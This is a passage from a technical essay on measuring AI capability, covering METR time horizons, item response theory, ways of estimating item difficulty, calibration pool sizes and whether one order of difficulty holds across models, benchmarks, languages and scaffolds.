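Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the underlying abilities from their fit, without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability in the IRT sense than of working time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing the horizon together with each model's chance of success at fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. That comes closer to showing the whole curve, and readers can see that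 it is flat between 4 and 15 minutes, because the lines for those two task lengths nearly coincide.

### The latest figures and the shortage of long tasks

Time horizons are least certain for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had few tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail, and none that took more than 30 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had 31 tasks longer than 8 hours but had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

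The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of them can greatly change the result. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the model may just be strong at this kind of work. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

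*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's current time horizon estimates. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the old suite, so these estimates depend on the tasks METR has just added.

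The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes all the horizons too long by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

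The choice of tasks still affects the result when a logistic curve is fitted, because the logistic shape is only approximate. If the shape were exact, extra ten-minute tasks would only make that part of the curve more precise. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, larger than any decision about the analysis. METR also says that updating the suite showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure, which Sun and colleagues ask every benchmark to do first.

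### More than one kind of difficulty

A single curve also leaves out factors other than task length, which decided most of GPT-5's outcomes on tasks near its horizon. That horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

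The November results support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that needs judgement, and users who do such work need a target that specifies more than length.

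ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates test items on 18 scales instead of a single axis of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The team included Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who had raised the question of difficulty for AI benchmarks in 2018. Some scales cover kinds of reasoning or attention, and others cover knowledge of particular fields. Each scale has a rubric that describes its levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above for extreme demand. A language model applied the rubrics to the items of 63 tasks. The researchers plotted the success rate of each of 15 language models against the level of demand on each scale, and took the level at which success falls to 50% as that model's ability on the scale.

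The result is a profile of 18 numbers. If an item demands level 4 in logical reasoning and level 3 in chemistry, a model with abilities of 5 in reasoning and 2 in chemistry will probably fail it for lack of chemistry. A model with 4.5 in reasoning and 4 in chemistry will probably succeed, although it reasons less well. A single difficulty rating for the item could not express this. Zhou and colleagues found that the demand levels predicted success on individual items better than methods that learn directly from the items' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor.

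The ratings are based on an item's content, so they don't change when stronger models arrive. But they depend on the rubrics and on how well a language model applies them, and the step from level 2 to level 3 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. It is also much harder to cover the different combinations of demands. A benchmark with plenty of items at every overall difficulty may have hardly any that require a lot of chemistry but little reasoning, and without such items it is hard to tell which demand caused a failure.

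### Doing without a common ranking

Choosing the mix in advance means giving up a single shared ranking. In the table of target mixes above, a company with mostly routine work should buy A, and one with mostly hard work should buy B. So a newspaper can't report which model is best, and a developer can't point to one number that shows its model has improved.

A developer who has already seen the results for A and B can also pick a target mix that favours either of them and describe it as the mix that matters. CAISI guarded against a similar temptation by committing to its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, and the same rule would work for target mixes. The rule works less well if the target has to change over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a benchmark's value for governance depends mostly on items close to the frontier of what models can do. Anyone who accepts that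 must revise the target as models improve, and every revision interrupts the record of scores.

Publishing success rates at each difficulty level lets users with different purposes agree on how to rank some pairs of models. If one model does at least as well as another at every level, it ranks at least as high however users weight the levels.

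## How difficulty is estimated and how far to trust it

Three of the four approaches need an estimate of each item's difficulty. Developers can ask experts, time people as they solve the item, count the models that solve it, fit an item response theory model to the results, or predict difficulty from the item's text. Some of these methods take one person a few minutes and others cost thousands of dollars, and they don't all measure the same thing.

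### Expert labels and solving times

The easiest way to estimate difficulty is to have an expert read each item and assign it to a tier, as in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The expert can do this before any model has attempted the item, and the tier doesn't change when stronger models arrive. But tiers only put items in order. They don't show whether a fourth-tier problem is twice or ten times as hard as a third-tier one, so anyone who turns tiers into weights has to make up the ratios.

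People and models also find different things hard. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ranking items by how many models failed them agreed with the human majority on only 62.9% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Solving times measure difficulty in minutes or hours, but they are expensive to collect. Timing one person on an eight-hour task takes a day of a specialist's paid work, and a reliable average needs several people. METR's averages include only successful attempts. People who would have needed the longest tend to give up, so the averages understate how long the hardest tasks take.

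Competitions already record how long people take to solve problems. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text, and the organisers record when the first team submits it. This first-solve time is the fastest of many attempts, so it depends on how many teams took part. If each team needs 10 hours on average and has the same chance of finishing in each minute it is still working, the first solve comes after an average of one hour with 10 teams and 12 minutes with 50. Real solving times are less random than this, so the effect is smaller. Teams also choose which challenges to try first, and a challenge that they all leave until late will look harder than it is.

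Human completion times predict fairly well how difficult tasks are for models. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that a task's IRT difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so weights based on time would exaggerate the differences between tasks in that range.

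### Solve rates and the pool behind them

Calculating solve rates from a response matrix is easy, but filling the matrix can be expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so a pool of 100 agents would cost $35,000 to $50,000. Many developers use public leaderboard results instead, which contain errors. For *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) downloaded 168 runs of SWE-bench Verified and had to discard two with faulty files. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as a failure.

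The larger problem is that a solve rate depends as much on the pool of models as on the item. For example, two items might have 1PL difficulties of 0 and 2, and there might be three pools, each made up of models with the same ability.

| Ability of the pool | Solve rate, easier item | Solve rate, harder item | Weight of the harder item relative to the easier (inverse solve rate) | Difference in log-odds |
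|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 4.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 1.1 | 2 |

The harder item counts for more than four times as much as the easier one with the weakest pool, but about the same with the strongest. The difference in log-odds, which 1PL estimates, is 2 for every pool. IRT can also compare items that different models attempted. If five out of ten models with ability 0 solve one item, and five out of ten with ability 2 solve another, both items have a solve rate of 0.5, but 1PL estimates that the second is two units harder.

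Another reason to prefer IRT to failure rates, according to Sun and colleagues, is that difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, not only on how many there are. But when every model has attempted every item, the 1PL model they use gives two items with the same number of solvers the same difficulty, even if strong models solved one and weak models solved the other. (The guessing parameter they add for multiple-choice tests changes this somewhat.) With complete data, 1PL therefore improves the spacing between items but not their order.

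IRT also can't determine how hard an item is if no run solved it, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits that result equally well. This applies to 27 of the 500 tasks in Bulut's data. A fit that includes a prior will still produce an estimate for these tasks, but the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

School testers usually try new questions on students first. Reviewing the results can take months or even a year, according to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). A language model that could judge difficulty by reading the question would avoid this delay.

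So far, language models have been poor at estimating question difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with official IRT difficulties based on students' answers. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. All ten models underestimated difficulty, most of them by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. The most accurate model had a typical error of 1.40 points, which was worse than the 1.19 from guessing the average difficulty for every question. Adding a constant to a model's ratings would correct the bias but not the order of the questions. The test was a little harsh because the models read English translations, with written descriptions in place of diagrams.

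Stronger models may be worse at judging how hard questions are for students. Wang and colleagues had models sort reading and writing questions from a college admissions test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions, GPT-5.4 labelled 5%, and GPT-5 labelled none. GPT-5's agreement with the official labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning to about 0.2 with more. This is probably because a model that can easily answer every question can't identify what students struggle with. In a separate test, telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43, which fits that explanation. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on labelled questions, reached 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the best large model.

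Another option is to have language models sit the exam in place of students and fit IRT to their answers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which difficulty estimates from GPT-3.5's simulated answers correlated at 0.83 with the real difficulties. It also finds that simulated test-takers generally make questions look too easy and vary less than real students, so they can rank questions correctly but put them on the wrong scale. Even the ranking isn't guaranteed, because a study of 65 models that Wang and colleagues cite found a correlation of only 0.35. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to train a model to reproduce how often students at each ability level choose each answer, and then calculate the difficulty of new questions from its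 predictions.

All of these studies try to predict what students find hard, whereas Ge and colleagues predicted what AI agents find hard on four coding benchmarks. They first estimated each task's IRT difficulty by fitting a 1PL model to existing results. They then gave a language model the problem description, surrounding code, reference solution and tests, and used it to score each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how easy it is to check a solution. Finally, they fitted a linear regression to predict the IRT difficulties from those scores.

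The researchers tested the predictions by measuring how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| What the predictor had not seen | Agent's average success rate only | Difficulty predicted from the task | IRT fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
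| Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predicted difficulty closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between knowing nothing about a task and having its results. The last column overstates performance because that fit included the results it was predicting. Adding the solution, tests and code to the problem description improved predictions considerably on SWE-bench Verified, where the description alone scored 0.786, but hardly at all on Terminal-Bench.

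This is accurate enough to tell a developer whether a draft benchmark has too many easy tasks, but not to set the weight of each task. Regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, so the hardest tasks, which difficulty weights affect most, will tend to look easier than they are.

### How many models a calibration needs

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while an AI benchmark may have a few dozen models and thousands of items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how this affects IRT. They used realistic item parameters and abilities from six benchmarks to simulate results under three IRT models, then checked how well four estimation methods recovered those values. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability; Markov chain Monte Carlo,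 which draws many plausible sets of values; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network.

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut cites the study's finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

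Sun and colleagues, however, say that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked a model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item between 4 and 32 times.

Both groups could be right, because 1PL requires estimating only one number per item, and Jiang and colleagues also tested more complex models. Bulut's simulations used a form of 1PL, with roughly 27 to 54 agents per leaderboard. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, even though some leaderboards had about as few agents as the pool that Jiang and colleagues found inadequate.

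Repeated attempts help too, up to a point. With $M$ models of equal overall ability and $N$ attempts each, the variance of an item's measured solve rate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}\right).$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of a single attempt by a given model, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between models in their chance of solving this item. More attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose models have a 50% chance of solving the item on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models.

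| Models | Attempts by each | Standard error of the solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14.4 points |
| 12 | 4 | 8.8 points |
| 12 | 32 | 6.2 points |
| 12 | unlimited | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |

In this example, 12 models with 32 attempts each are as informative as 64 models with one attempt each, but no number of attempts would make the 12 models as informative as 100 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) likewise says that querying a model again reduces noise but doesn't create another independent test-taker.

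The accuracy of difficulty estimates also depends on how the models' abilities are spread. Suppose 12 models each attempt two items once, and the items have difficulties of −1 and 1. If the models' abilities run evenly from −3 to 3, an average of 7.7 models solve the easier item and 4.3 solve the harder one. That gap is almost twice its standard deviation, so the estimates will usually rank the items correctly. If six models have an ability of −3 and six have an ability of 3, the averages are 6.6 and 5.4, and the gap is no bigger than its standard deviation, because both items are too hard for the weak group and too easy for the strong one. Sun and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing models from every tier.

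#### Checking the estimates on other models

The evidence that 12 models are enough is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues refitted the difficulties 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and compared the results with the original estimates. The average correlation was at least 0.972 on every benchmark, and the lowest for any single refit was 0.914. But each refit shared 11 models with the original. If each item's difficulty were just the average of 12 unrelated numbers, one per model, leaving one out would still give a correlation of $\sqrt{11/12}$, or about 0.957. The real estimates are surely more reliable than such averages, since models largely agree on which items are hard, but this check provides little evidence of that.

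A stricter check compares difficulty estimates from two groups with no models in common, whose correlation would be zero if the estimates were unrelated. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.992 between estimates from two random groups of 500 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU.

One can use that result to estimate what smaller pools would achieve. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in test theory, gives the expected correlation between two separate pools of $k$ models:

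$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}.$$

A correlation of 0.992 between two groups of 500 models implies that $r_1$, the correlation for single models, is about 0.20. Two random pools of 100 models should then correlate at 0.96, two pools of 30 at 0.88, and two pools of 12 at 0.75. Sun and colleagues' pool should do better than 0.75, because its models are better spread in ability and made several attempts. But the MMLU figures are probably too high. The 1,000 models include duplicates and close relatives, and they come from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so the two groups were more alike than independent pools would be.

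With 1PL, 12 well-chosen models are probably enough to separate easy items from hard ones and to describe a benchmark's overall mix of difficulty, but they are an unreliable basis for weighting each item individually. The claim is untested for agent benchmarks because Sun and colleagues did not run their leave-one-out check on them.

If more models aren't available, testers can sometimes get more information from each one. For some models, testers can see the probability assigned to each option on a multiple-choice question. They can then record the correct option's probability, such as 0.9 or 0.55, instead of recording a 1 for a right answer. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right and wrong answers. But many companies don't release the probabilities, and a model that reasons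 before answering doesn't produce them in a form that testers can use directly.

### Discrimination and regularization

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty because it describes the slope of an item's curve, and estimating a slope requires accurate success rates at several levels of ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how unstable it can be. They fitted 2PL to the results of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests on which refusing counts as correct. They then randomly split the models in half, fitted 2PL to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half.

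The AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in the first half of the models had, on average, only 28% as much in the second half. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the figure was 38%. Since 2PL weights correct answers by discrimination, those AdvBench items would have counted for about 3.6 times as much as the second half's results justified.

Part of the drop comes from choosing the top 25, which favours items whose estimates were too high by chance. The other cause is that some estimates have no upper limit. For example, suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two stronger ones solve an item. If the item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, 2PL gives this exact pattern a probability of 26%. The probability rises to 65% with a discrimination of 3 and to 99% with a discrimination of 10. The fit keeps improving as the discrimination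 grows, so the best estimate is infinite, even though four results are weak evidence that the item separates stronger from weaker models perfectly.

Regularization prevents this by subtracting a penalty for implausible values. For discrimination, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior, which amounts to maximising

$$\ell - \sum_j \frac{(\log a_j - m)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $m$ is the typical value of $\log a_j$, and $s$ sets how far from it an item can go before the penalty becomes large. They added a similar penalty for extreme difficulties. In the four-model example, with $m = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, the estimated discrimination is about 1.25. If there were ten models at each of the four abilities and the results were just as clear-cut, it would be about 3.8, because the evidence would now outweigh more of the penalty.

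With regularization, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This measure somewhat favors regularization, because a penalty strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would score 100% but show nothing about how items differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their penalty left most estimates unchanged, which suggests that it mainly shrank the extreme ones. Even so, the top AdvBench items lost about a third of their apparent discrimination when tested on other models, with far more than 12 models in each half.

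Falling back on 1PL is not always justified, because it assumes that all items discriminate equally, and statistical tests rejected that assumption on all eight safety benchmarks. Bulut also found that 2PL fits better on SWE-bench Verified, but the abilities estimated by the two models correlated at 0.995, so 1PL works nearly as well there for ranking agents.

Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that anyone can run on their own benchmark, and Bulut followed their advice. The tester treats the fitted abilities and item parameters as true, generates artificial results from them for the same number of AI models and items, and fits the statistical model again. If the second fit can't recover those known values from data that satisfy every assumption, the first fit doesn't deserve much trust either. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because real AI models may not follow the formula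 that generated the artificial results.

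## Whether one order of difficulty holds for all models

Giving each item a single difficulty number assumes that an item that is hard for one model is hard for the others too. IRT makes this assumption by using a single ability to predict a model's chances on every item. Under 1PL, all models find the items hard in the same order, and a model with a higher ability has a better chance on every item. 2PL allows the order of difficulty to differ between weak and strong models when items have different discriminations. But it still ranks the models in the same order on every item, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*.

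IRT also assumes local independence, which means that once a model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. This assumption fails when items share a text, can be solved with the same trick, or depend on a second ability.

### A pool with two kinds of model

Suppose a test has equal numbers of software and mathematics items, and a calibration pool has 15 models that are better at software and five that are better at mathematics.

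| | Software items | Mathematics items | Raw accuracy | Inverse solve-rate weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 software-leaning models | 80% | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| 5 mathematics-leaning models | 40% | 80% | 60% | 63% |
| **Solve rate in the pool** | **70%** | **50%** | | |

The mathematics items look harder only because most models in the pool are bad at mathematics. Giving these items more weight puts the mathematics-leaning models ahead of the software-leaning ones, and the order would reverse if the pool had the opposite mix. Weights based on solve rates therefore favour whichever kind of model is rarer in the pool.

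1PL gives both kinds of model the same ability if they attempt every item, because their total scores are equal. But a software-leaning model that attempts only the software items looks better than average, since it solves 80% of them against a pool average of 70%. If it attempts only the mathematics items, it looks worse than average. IRT's main advantage over raw accuracy is that it can compare models with incomplete results, but this requires all the items to measure a single ability.

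Testers can check for this with the statistic Yen's Q3. They subtract each model's predicted chance of success from its actual result, then correlate the remainders for each pair of items. In the example, these correlations are about 0.12 for two mathematics items and −0.13 for a mathematics item and a software item, when they should all be close to zero. With only 20 models, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so testers have to look for patterns across many pairs. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which applies IRT to the grading of open-ended answers, recommends the check but leaves it for future work.

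### The evidence for one common ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found almost the same share, 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The two results aren't independent, because both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis.

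Some of this agreement only reflects general progress over time. Suppose that, among models released in the same month, scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If progress adds a shared standard deviation of 10 points across a pool of models spanning several years, the two benchmarks will correlate at 0.8 across that pool. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations.

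A common factor seems to remain after accounting for release dates. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for the drop included zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71.

Simple models also predict results well. Bulut used 1PL difficulties to choose 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for each agent, picking each task based on the agent's results so far. The abilities estimated from those tasks correlated at 0.98 with the abilities estimated from all 500. Such a high correlation would hardly be possible if the order of difficulty varied much between agents, although it is easier to reach when accuracies range as widely as they did here, from 0.4% to 79%.

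Studies have found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one study that found three factors and another that found a single factor that explains 65.6% of the variance. Zhu cites a third that found eight, and notes that the count depends on both the data and the rule for deciding when a factor is real.

Zhu therefore added a test of prediction. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work, but under standard rules, they did not form a separate factor. When Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, an average score explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well. A single number captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not quite all of them.

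Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four, so the drop could easily be chance.

Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. That average mostly follows from the removal itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4. The more interesting results are the positive correlations between the harder mathematics and science tests (0.59) and between a school arithmetic test and a programming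 test (0.53).

### Claude models and the domain versions of the ECI

The best-known second dimension separates Claude models from the rest. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI explained about half the variance. The second gave positive weight to agentic benchmarks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This evidence is weak by itself because the second component was only borderline significant. Epoch also filled in missing scores from the most similar cases in the data, which may have made related models look more alike than they are.

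Epoch's domain versions of the ECI have since shown much the same split. To calculate a model's Math-ECI, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimates the model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at mathematics as a model with a general ECI of 160 would be expected to be. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported that most generations of Claude had done better on software and worse on mathematics than their general scores predicted, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had narrowed the mathematics gap to a point or less.

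In September 2026, the top-ranked model differed between the domain versions. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a record Math-ECI of 170.

| | General ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 164 and a slope of 0.1, the general scores predict 55% for Astra and 50% for Fable 5.1, while the software scores predict 50% for Astra and 57% for Fable 5.1. An index that gives extra weight to its hardest items would therefore favour Astra if most of those items are mathematics problems, and Fable 5.1 if most are software tasks.

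Epoch suggests two explanations for why one dimension dominates. A single deep ability may improve everything at once, or developers may improve many separate abilities together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, and Epoch regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. If the abilities are separate, the order of difficulty depends on what developers have chosen to work on, so frozen difficulty weights can become outdated when developers' priorities change.

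### Answer formats, languages and scaffolds

A second dimension can also come from something much less interesting than a skill. Luo and colleagues studied the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They used a latent space model, which adds a distance to 1PL:

$$\log\frac{P_{mj}}{1-P_{mj}} = \theta_m - b_j - \lVert z_m - w_j \rVert.$$

Here $z_m$ and $w_j$ are the positions of model $m$ and item $j$ on a map. The further apart they are, the less likely the model is to solve the item, whatever its ability. Two models with the same ability can therefore differ in which items are hard for them.

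Items that were close together on the map often had the same correct answer. On a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" formed one group and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another. Grouping by answer was stronger when models chose a letter than when the evaluators scored the full text of each option, so some of it reflects how the test was run. Removing the estimated effect of models' preferences for particular answers moved two models hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions, though their scores differed by only 14 correct answers.

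Translating an item can also change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used the results of 102 models on MGSM, which has the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, to estimate difficulties separately for each language. Agreement between the 11 orders of difficulty was 0.544, on a scale where identical orders score 1 and random ones would average 0.09. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between two languages. German and Russian correlated at 0.72, but French and Telugu at only 0.19. Discriminations agreed much less than difficulties, at 0.185 on the same scale. Much of the disagreement came from particular items that became easier or harder in translation, so adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language doesn't fix it.

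Which items are hard for a model also depends on where it was developed. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models on questions about local culture, in both the local language and English. On questions about Chinese culture, asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6 on average, and by about 2.2 for models developed in China. Difficulty estimated from mostly American models would therefore overstate how hard the Chinese versions are for Chinese models. The estimates assume that translation leaves each item's difficulty unchanged. The MGSM results contradict this for individual items, but an average over many items can still be roughly right.

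An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software around the model. Bulut estimated the scaffold's influence using the 35 SWE-bench Verified runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. The model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The uncertainty ranges were wide, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

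There are some large exceptions to those averages. A scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds. Bulut's method also assumes that each task is equally hard in every scaffold. A scaffold with a web browser might help only on tasks that require looking something up, which would change the order of difficulty. These percentages don't measure such changes.

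### Where people and models disagree

Weights based on human solving time or expert labels work only if people and models find the same items hard, which is only partly true. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language, mostly tests of how well they judge the meaning of texts, and found a rank correlation of 0.52. With so few combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

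*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that its developers expected to be hard for people, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those they expected to be easy. The tasks expected to be easy often require seeing and manipulating things on a screen, which people do with little effort.

Models can also solve many items that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and models, with three human judgments per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Three judgments is a small sample. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle, three people will still all miss it about a third of the time. But Aya Expanse 32B, a weaker model, solved only 17.8% of those 43 puzzles, compared with 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were right, so the human results do measure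 something that is hard for some models.

Training data explains part of the difference. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* that models had more trouble than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers are numbers or have no Wikipedia entry. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but models' accuracy on their weakest topics was little better than chance at every level. Giving extra weight to expert questions on those topics would mostly reward lucky guesses.

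A refit of the ECI with data up to August 2026 shows why it is hard to place people and models on one scale. People without specialist training find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and can do little more than guess at graduate-level science questions, while the reverse has been true of many models. The refit estimates four capabilities instead of one (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests) and adds several groups of people as test-takers. It places the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. The puzzle result may already be out of date, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of those puzzles.

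Weights based on human time can therefore be badly wrong as a measure of what is hard for a model. Copying figures out of 50 documents might take a person an hour, and lining up two shapes on a screen might take a minute. With weights proportional to time, the copying would count 60 times as much, even if every model can copy the figures and half of them can't line up the shapes. The same weights make sense for estimating how much human work a model can take over, because doing the copying saves a person an hour regardless of how hard the task is for the model.

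The time people need for a task can still match its difficulty for models, on average, within one kind of work. *BRIDGE* (2026) relies on this to convert difficulty estimated from models' results into human completion time, so that developers don't have to time people on each new benchmark. METR's time-horizon paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), warns that the people it timed knew less about the projects than regular employees would, which may have made the tasks look longer than they are. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the link between human time and agents' success holds only partly for general computer use.

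### Separate scales, several abilities or a warning

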